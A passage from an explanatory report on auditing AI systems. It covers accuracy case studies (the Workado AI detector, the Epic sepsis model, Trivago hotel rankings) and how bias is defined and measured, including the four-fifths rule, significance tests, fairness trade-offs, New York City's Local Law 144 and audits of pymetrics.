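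The case study reports weaknesses in the test. SoftServe checked the recommendations with a computer program it had written from the guidelines, but the program didn't cover some unusual cases. The hospital had also changed the tool's instructions slightly so that it would list the facts in a format the program could read, so SoftServe tested a slightly different system from the original. And 100 reports could not represent the variety of documents the hospital handles. The case study mentions 1,000 as the number needed to estimate accuracy in real use.

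The tool's accuracy is confidential. The AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the results of any of the 17 tests, because it wanted to learn how organisations choose and run tests. That may well have made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot provides evidence about testing and almost none about whether the products work. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, published by the foundation, reports that the main lesson was that running tests and computing numbers is easy, but knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them is hard.

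In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval. By 2026, AI Verify Foundation case studies from the programme covered areas including legal services, healthcare and customer service.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

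Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with the company over that figure.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind its tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it publicly online. They trained it to recognise AI-written research abstracts, with half of the examples written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company also told them the tool worked on text from other models, such as Claude and Bard.

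The students had also published results for non-academic text, where Workado could have seen the problem. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

These two figures measure different things, and the FTC didn't always distinguish them. Its April press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but 53.2% is the tool's sensitivity. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones. The complaint compares the tool to a coin toss, which is fair for AI-written text but not for human writing, where a coin would wrongly flag half of the texts. A student accused of cheating would care much more about the tool's results on human writing.

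The FTC relied on the students' numbers and did not report any tests of its own. No court examined the numbers, because Workado settled. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The commissioners approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless the company has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. That evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado must also keep the evidence and notify eligible customers of the settlement.

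The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that is right 75% of the time, as long as it said so and could prove it. In a case like this, the product is judged against the company's own advertising, so a more modest claim sets a lower standard.

### The Epic sepsis model

Accuracy figures may not hold elsewhere even when the developer tested its product on the right kind of case. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. Epic, an American company whose software stores patient records in many hospitals, supplied a model that regularly scored patients' risk of sepsis. The company developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

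*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

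They then examined the alerts the model would produce at a score of 6 or more, a cut-off within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital would before relying on it. The objection has some merit, because a different cut-off would have changed the number of alerts, but it would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible cut-off. Casey Ross reported for the medical news outlet STAT in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company was changing the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients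 before using it. If every hospital needs to do that, the developer can't give a single accuracy figure that shows how well each hospital's version will work.

The definition of onset matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a model at Michigan. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others about 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and before doctors had ordered a blood culture the model did little better than guess. It seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A developer who included the later scores could report a high figure honestly and still mislead a hospital that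 wanted early warnings.

Both studies used one health system's patients and versions of the model from before Epic's changes had spread. They are good evidence that the original figures did not hold at Michigan, but they don't show how well the revised model works anywhere.

### Trivago's hotel ranking

Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites. For each hotel, it displayed one offer far more prominently than the rest. In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the company, arguing that its television advertisements and website led people to believe it would help them find the cheapest price.

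The Trivago case had an unusually clear criterion, and the ground truth was easy to find because Trivago held the competing prices. The ACCC reported in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* (2020) that, according to the company's own data, 66.8% of listings had a more expensive offer in the top position, ahead of a cheaper one. After experts for both sides gave evidence about the algorithm, the Federal Court found that the algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago for a click. Outsiders could have spotted some of the cheaper offers by browsing the website, but they could not have worked out how much weight the algorithm gave those payments.

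A more expensive offer may be better value if it includes breakfast or free cancellation. An auditor who used "best value" as the criterion might have found far fewer bad rankings, but someone would first have had to set a value on those extras. The court judged Trivago by the impression it had given customers. It ruled against the company in January 2020, and an appeal failed later that year. In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

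The 66.8% figure is not evidence of how Trivago ranks hotels now. It also doesn't measure how many people paid more than they needed to, because some would have scrolled past the first offer.

### What people did with the outputs

These audits measured outputs, and an error in an output does harm only if someone acts on it. In the news study, a poor attribution matters most to readers who would have followed it to the source. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, so the true share could differ, but it suggests that many readers would never discover a bad citation and might not have used a good one. To learn whether the answers left people with false beliefs, researchers would have to show the answers to some people and not others, then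 test what each group believed.

In 12 of Singapore's 17 applications, a person was involved before the output took effect and could catch mistakes. An error rate measured on the tool alone would overstate the harm if these reviewers were careful, but it would be about right if they approved everything. The foundation's examples of accuracy measures cover the tools' output but not how many errors the reviewers let through.

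The Michigan sepsis study came closer to answering this question, because Wong and colleagues also checked when patients received antibiotics. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and doctors had already treated all but 183 of them promptly with antibiotics. The alerts could therefore have sped up treatment for at most 7% of all patients with sepsis, and the study could not show how many of those 183 would have received antibiotics sooner.

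## How bias is defined and measured

Someone who calls an AI system biased may mean that it treats similar people differently, that it gives one group fewer benefits, or that it makes more mistakes about one group. A system can have any one of these faults without the others, so an auditor has to decide which ones to look for before choosing a measure.

### Three meanings of bias

The résumé experiments tested whether similar cases were treated differently. *AgentFairBench* (2026) applied the same kind of paired test to AI agents, using 24 invented profiles. In one hiring test, a Claude Sonnet model selected 64.6% of the profiles when they had names associated with Black women and 50% when the names were associated with white men.

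Unequal outcomes can arise when a system treats like cases alike. A loan tool that looks only at income gives the same answer to two applicants who earn the same, but it approves a smaller share of applicants from a poorer group. The lender could close the gap by accepting lower incomes from that group, but then two applicants with the same income could get different answers. American lawyers call different treatment "disparate treatment" and unequal outcomes "disparate impact".

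Correcting unequal outcomes can itself be discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, describes a case involving the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the department threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the department had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

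Unequal error rates are harder to see than unequal approval rates. Suppose the loan tool approves half of each group, but it chooses well in group A and almost at random in group B because the developer had few records of group B borrowers. The tool then rejects a much larger share of the good borrowers in group B than in group A.

### What makes a difference unintended

An auditor who reports "unintended" bias hasn't shown that the owner meant well. The word means that a difference counts even if nobody wanted it. US employment law took this position in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with doing the jobs well, and both requirements kept out more Black workers than white ones. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions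 did not save the requirements. (Duke Power had introduced a new written test on the day the law took effect, so the finding about intent was controversial.)

A difference also has to lack a justification, and most hard cases turn on that.

Suppose the loan tool never receives an applicant's race but does receive the language of the application form. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, give spoken language as an example of a feature that can stand in for race. If the model learned to mark down forms in Spanish, this would be a clear case of unintended bias, because nobody at the lender chose to penalise Hispanic applicants. Deleting the race column would not have prevented it. The auditor can test for this bias by changing the language of the form while keeping the financial details the same. A lender would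 struggle to justify selecting on language, though an employer hiring interpreters could.

A disparity that the owner knows about and keeps is harder to classify as intended or unintended. If the lender learns that its impact ratio is 0.75 and changes nothing, it still may not want the gap. The Supreme Court's test of discriminatory purpose, which the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, is whether a decision-maker chose a policy at least partly because of its effects on a group. Tolerating those effects does not meet that test. But a lot depends on what else the lender could have done. In its hiring guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US workplace discrimination law, tells employers that when two procedures serve their purpose about equally well, they should use the one with less adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law much more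 narrowly but also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference of intent.

If another cut-off would have given the lender a ratio of 0.85 with the same repayments and costs, "unintended" no longer describes the gap well. The gap still belongs in a bias audit. The auditor should record when the lender learned of it and which alternatives the lender considered, and leave motive to a court.

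The law requires some differences between groups. The EEOC guidelines leave intact any federal duty or right to prefer Native Americans who live on or near a reservation for jobs there. A hiring tool that applies this preference produces a difference that lawmakers intended, so the auditor only needs to check that the tool applies it correctly. More often, the law requires a rule that leads to a gap. A bus company must reject drivers without the right licence, and if fewer women than men hold one, the company will reject more women. The licence rule justifies that part of the gap but not any gap among applicants who hold the licence, so the auditor should compare those applicants separately.

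### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The loan tool's selection rates of 60% and 45% gave an impact ratio of 0.75. With more than two groups, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one. Some researchers subtract the rates instead, which gives a gap of 15 percentage points for the loan tool.

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the EEOC and three other US agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio above 0.8 generally doesn't count as evidence, but the guidelines allow exceptions to both. A smaller gap can count if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if a recruiting drive has changed who applies. Suppose an employer hires 20% of male applicants and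 20 of 100 female applicants. It then advertises widely to women and hires 30 of 200, while still hiring 20% of the men. It has hired ten more women than before, but their selection rate has dropped from 20% to 15% and the impact ratio from 1 to 0.75.

Technical papers often overstate the legal authority of the four-fifths rule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. According to Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, it has never been a legal rule, and federal appeals courts have refused to treat it as decisive. A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Statistical evidence of a disparity is only the first step in a court case. The employer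 can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs.

The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines. It has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion treats a disparity only as evidence that someone probably discriminated on purpose. It does not change the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An auditor can still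 use 0.8 as a criterion, but should describe it as a convention.

The four-fifths rule is odd in some ways. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. But the second employer looks much worse if the auditor counts rejections instead of hires. It rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be turned away.

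### Chance and small groups

An impact ratio gives the size of a difference but takes no account of how easily chance could have produced it. For that, auditors commonly use the two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the system has no real tendency to favour either group, z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. American employment specialists usually round 1.96 to two standard deviations, the threshold that NILG (2026), an employers' association, teaches in its training. DCI Consulting gives the example of an employer that selects 35 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The z for that gap is about 2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

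With 30 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 35% give a ratio of 0.7, well below four-fifths, but a z of only about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more about 24% of the time. (35% of 30 is 10.5 people. Selecting 10 gives a z of 1.3 and selecting 11 gives 1.0.) The lender's tool has the same 15-point gap, but with 600 and 400 applicants its z is about 4.7.

A low z in a small sample does not show that the system is unbiased. If its true long-run rates were 50% and 35%, a test with 30 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. At those rates, z reaches 1.96 with about 85 people in each group.

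The four-fifths rule can also flag a system that ignores group membership. If such a system selects half of all applicants, and each of two groups has 30 people, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about 38% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many real cases of bias and fails many harmless practices. Raghavan and Kim show that changing two hiring decisions can reverse a result. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67 against women, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would be 0.67 against men. They contrast this with a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, where the same ratio is stronger evidence of a difference. The difference at the larger firm is still not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (z = 1.6).

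With very large samples, the significance test becomes too sensitive. Selection rates of 50% and 49% with 50,000 people in each group give a z-score of about 3.2, though the ratio of the rates is 0.98 and few people would call the gap important. An auditor therefore needs a criterion for the size of the difference as well as one for whether it could be due to chance.

Some groups are too small for any statistical test to show bias. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group of four about 6% of the time by luck, so no result for that group can reach the usual 5% significance level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes. They matter most when auditors combine attributes, as in a test for Native American women, because each combination leaves fewer people. When a group is too small,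 the auditor's finding is that the data can't settle whether the system is biased against it, and the auditor can pool several years of data or run paired tests.

When an audit checks many groups, some impact ratios will be low by chance. *AgentFairBench* calculated 34 ratios, and only the Claude result, at 0.774, was below 0.8. That result is probably not just chance, because a separate test on the same case remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, 24 invented profiles can't show how the model treats real applicants.

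Verdicts close to a threshold can also change for purely technical reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether gaps between groups still passed a limit of five percentage points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval included the limit, and in none of the other 43. If auditors report the interval beside the verdict, readers can see whether it includes the limit.

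### Measures that depend on who is qualified

Selection rates don't show whether the system picked the right people. The true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) do, but they require ground truth about who was qualified, meaning who would repay the loan or do the job well.

| Measure | Calculation for each group | Name for equality between groups |
|---|---|---|
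| Selection rate | People selected ÷ all applicants | Statistical parity or demographic parity |
| True positive rate | Qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | Error rate balance or equalised odds, if true positive rates are equal too |
| Precision | Qualified people selected ÷ all people selected | Predictive parity |

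A gap in true positive rates means that qualified members of one group are less likely to be selected. A gap in precision means that selection is weaker evidence of ability for one group, and a manager who notices this may start to discount that group's successful candidates.

These measures need more data than selection rates do, because each one uses only some of the people. In one hospital dataset in *Same Model, Different People*, the comparison of true positive rates by race used groups of only 43 and 31 cases.

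### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 20 of 100 in group B. The lender's tool approves 50 people in group A, 40 of them qualified, and 20 in group B, 16 of them qualified. In both groups, the tool approves 80% of qualified applicants (the true positive rate), and 80% of the people it approves are qualified (the precision). But the selection rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, an impact ratio of 0.4, and the false positive rates are 20% (10 of 50 unqualified applicants) and 5% (4 of 80).

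The lender could adjust the tool for group B to equalise something else. The table keeps the true positive rate at 80% throughout.

| | Group A | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal false positive rate | Group B, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 | 50 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Approved and qualified | 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
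| Impact ratio | – | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |

No column for group B matches group A on every row. A better tool would only partly help. Group B has 20 qualified applicants, so if the lender approves 50 people from that group, precision can't exceed 40%, even if the tool finds all 20.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this conflict. With the true positive rate written as TPR, it is:

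false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

where p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. It follows from counting the same people in two ways. Among those approved, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − precision)/precision. The number of qualified people approved is also TPR × p × the size of the group, and the number of unqualified people approved is the false positive rate × (1 − p) × the size of the group. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives the identity. For group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, except when the tool makes no false positive errors at all.

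Chouldechova was writing about a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both claims were correct. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal for the two groups, that difference in reoffending alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

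Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1, before anyone has set a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
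- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, each of which must be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. In group A, where p is 0.5, x must equal 1 − y. In group B, where p is 0.2, x must be a quarter of 1 − y. Both hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

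The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. In an approximate version, a method that nearly meets all three conditions must be nearly perfect or face nearly equal base rates. Even so, a system need not be badly unfair by any measure. If 45 people in group B were qualified instead of 20, the same precision and true positive rate would give false positive rates of 20% and 16% and an impact ratio of 0.9, which many people would accept.

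### Which measure an audit should use

The main objection to selection rates is that they don't account for whether applicants are qualified. Raghavan and Kim point out that such tests don't measure whether an assessment is correct. In the example, the lender could reach an impact ratio of 1 by approving 50 people from group B at random. It would then turn away about 10 of the group's 20 good borrowers and lend to about 40 people who couldn't repay, which would help the group little.

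Defenders of selection rates reply that measured qualification may itself be biased. Suppose 40 people in group B would do a job well, but managers rate only half of them fairly, so only 20 are recorded as good workers. A hiring tool that learned from these ratings selects 16 of those 20 and 4 others. The auditor calculates a true positive rate of 80%, but the real rate is between 40% and 50%, depending on how many of the 4 others are good workers whom the managers underrated. The tool passes an audit of equal opportunity because the audit relies on the same biased ratings the tool learned from. A low impact ratio would at least have prompted someone to ask about the ratings. A health-care algorithm that used cost in place of medical need had a similar fault.

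The strength of this reply depends on the records. Managers can rate people unfairly more easily than a lender can misrecord a repayment, although a borrower charged a higher interest rate is more likely to default. An auditor can also check the ratings directly, such as by asking several supervisors to grade samples of work without knowing who produced them. Selection rates have a weakness too, because they depend on who applies, as the recruiting example showed.

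The right measure of bias also depends on how the system is used. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can suit employment or admissions but finds them hard to defend for predicting crime. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, the worst error is a false positive, and a gap in false positive rates means one group receives more undeserved punishment. False negatives do more harm when the rating leads to a place on a support programme, because the people missed don't get that support. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to care about calibration in both cases. If the same score reflects different levels of risk in different groups, people using the scores have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

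Practical limits often determine which measure of bias an audit uses. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who audit hiring tools, understand why New York City's hiring law relies on impact ratios, since an auditor can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. But they call the ratio limited and misleading as a test of fairness. Raghavan and Kim also worry about how developers use it. Many run the test during development, remove the data that contribute to a gap, and rebuild the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim want developers and auditors to combine selection rates with measures that use the outcomes in the training data. Those outcomes are available before the system goes into use but are often missing afterwards.

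An impact ratio is probably best used as a warning. It is easy to calculate, and if it is low, the system's owner has to explain why and show that the system measures something relevant. People disagree about how much proof that takes. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The EEOC, which she chaired, asks employers in its guidelines for a study linking the test to the work. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and similar measures are related to the job, and would condemn only those with no plausible connection to it. An auditor who adopts that standard will find very little bias. Where the outcome records are sound, error rates and precision give a firmer answer than either standard.

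The auditor should state in advance which measure of bias will decide the result, as with any other criterion, and publish the results for the other measures alongside it. When base rates differ between groups, the system will usually look fair on at least one measure.

### Scores and cut-offs

Many systems produce a score, and people decide later how to use it. An auditor who tests the scores at a single point can miss differences between groups elsewhere in the range. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise comparing the groups' average scores. They also criticise the method New York City adopted, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

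In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 in group A and 15 in group B. The averages are equal and half of each group scores above the median, so both measures give a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, it selects about 25% of group B and 2% of group A, a ratio of 0.09. If it rejects only people who score below 40, about 98% of group A and 75% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.77. Both cut-offs fail the four-fifths rule, with group A disadvantaged at the higher one and group B at the lower one.

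Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 job candidates from ten models that one recruitment company had trained. They applied the four-fifths rule to each model for gender and for ethnicity, using both the median score and the company's real cut-off, which was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The two cut-offs gave different results in four of the 20 comparisons. In three of those four, the ratio fell below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, so the median test missed the bias. The median test was usually right, but it was wrong often enough to matter in a pass-or-fail audit.

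They propose averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or calculating the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. Either method would catch the bell-curve example. But both give many cut-offs that no employer would use, such as one that lets 95% of candidates through, the same weight as realistic ones unless the auditor adjusts the weights. An auditor who knows the real cut-off should test there first, and then at nearby values in case the employer changes it.

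Employers often have no fixed cut-off. Raghavan and Kim describe employers who work down a ranked list until someone accepts the job, or who treat the score as one consideration among several. A developer could also choose a cut-off that equalises selection rates while the ranking above it still favours one group. Suppose 100 people pass, 50 from each group, but the top 20 all come from group A. If the employer interviews only those 20, nobody from group B gets an interview. To check for this, the auditor can calculate selection rates for the top 10, 20 and 50 places, with those sizes based on how many people the employer has interviewed in the past.

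## Bias audits of hiring systems

Researchers and regulators have tested AI hiring tools for bias more thoroughly than most other AI tools. Some auditors compare the rates at which a tool selected real applicants from different groups. Others run paired tests with made-up applications. A tool can do well by one method and badly by the other.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, requires bias audits that rely on records. The law applies when an employer bases a decision on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate.

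If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool only produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The auditor makes these calculations for men and women, for the racial and ethnic groups in federal employment reports, and for each combination of sex and race. They do not cover age or disability. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear when sex and race are considered separately. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67.

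The data must come from real use of the tool, by one employer or several. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own. Auditors may use test data instead when there aren't enough real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rules don't define. The published summary must then explain where the test data came from.

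The rules don't limit the age of the records or require them to come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some published audits were from elsewhere, based on the mix of groups. They would accept only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exception because it removes small groups, such as Native Americans, that the law should protect. A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, which is more than enough for a reliable rate, while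 an audit of 500 would have to include a group of ten.

The calculations also leave out people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor has to report how many there are but not how many of them the tool selected, and the rules don't limit their number. The rules also don't require a significance test or set a pass mark, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 can meet the audit requirement just as a tool with a ratio of 1 can.

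### The company's figures and a paid audit of pymetrics

The best-documented case in hiring is pymetrics, a company that used short online games to measure job applicants' traits, such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like a group of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role. The model labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers could ignore the label, but Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

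The company's own researchers examined 60 jobs and about 400,000 candidates from 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio across jobs was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The Black–white ratio varied between jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8.

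In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors were free to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem.

pymetrics gave them its source code and the working files for seven completed models, along with the training and test data for one of the seven. The company's rule was that every model must have an impact ratio above 0.8 before release. The auditors confirmed that the standard code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They also played the part of a dishonest employer who supplies doctored staff data, for example by having one person play the games 50 times.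 They could not get a biased model past the checks this way.

The software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the checks and releasing a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. This could have distorted the results, because pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players. Filling the gaps by other methods made little difference to the ratios at the cut-offs the company used.

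Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to a long list of limits. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predicted success at work.

The most important limit was that pymetrics tested its models on reference groups rather than on applicants for the job in question. Each model's reference group typically had more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each demographic group. A model could pass on the reference group and still produce a low ratio among the people who applied. pymetrics said it checked applicants' results after release and replaced any model that failed, but the audit did not cover those checks.

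### How pooling hides a disparity

Combining the results for several jobs can hide a disparity. In this invented example, each of two jobs has 500 Black and 500 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.0 |

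The ratio for each job is below four-fifths, to the disadvantage of white applicants in the first job and Black applicants in the second, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers behind the 2026 pymetrics study, gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who is turned down for a finance job.

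Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with the same rates for white and Black applicants. If 800 white and 200 Black applicants apply for the first job, and 200 white and 800 Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.47, though the ratio within each job is 1. Employers as well as applicants therefore have a reason to want separate figures for each job.

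Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job. New York's rules let a vendor combine records from several employers, and the official worked example appears to merge all the records into one calculation. A vendor with the two jobs in the table could apparently publish a ratio of 1.0 and comply.

Many jobs have too few applicants to test alone, which is a good reason to combine them. An auditor who combines jobs can still calculate a ratio for each one with enough applicants and publish how many of these ratios fall below 0.8. Averaging the ratios is not an adequate substitute, because high and low ratios cancel out, as they do when jobs are combined.

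### The pymetrics results, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. These covered 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, the company could not edit or veto the research.

Across all the models combined, 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants were recommended. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was therefore 0.90, which is consistent with the company's conclusion that nothing needed scrutiny.

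The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the two-proportion z was at least 1.96. They tested a group only in positions where at least 30 of its members had stated their race. For Black applicants, 772 of the 1,746 positions met that minimum.

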